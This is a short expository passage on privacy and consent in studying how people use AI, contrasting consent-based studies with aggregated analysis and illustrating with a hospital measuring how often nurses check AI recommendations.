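Researchers usually ask people's permission before analysing their individual data, as OpenAI and MIT did by obtaining explicit consent for the experiment in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Consent means less at work, where a nurse, for example, may not feel free to refuse her employer. Asking for consent can also distort the results if careful people are more willing to take part. Baumann and colleagues warn that the developers in *SWE-chat*, who all chose to publish their logs, may not be typical.

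Anthropic used software that groups similar activity, leaves out groups with too few people and keeps researchers from reading individual conversations. A hospital could similarly report only monthly totals for the whole unit. It would need to be careful about breaking the totals down further, because a figure for the night shift may describe only three people.

However, the unit's totals don't show how much checking varies between nurses, which the hospital needs to know. If the unit checks 60% of recommendations, every nurse may be checking 60%, or half may be checking 90% and the other half 30%. The catch rate is 54% either way. The first pattern suggests that everyone is short of time, while the second might mean that half the staff never learned how to check properly. Someone outside the nurses' chain of command could look at the individual records, tell the manager which pattern they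 show, and delete the names.
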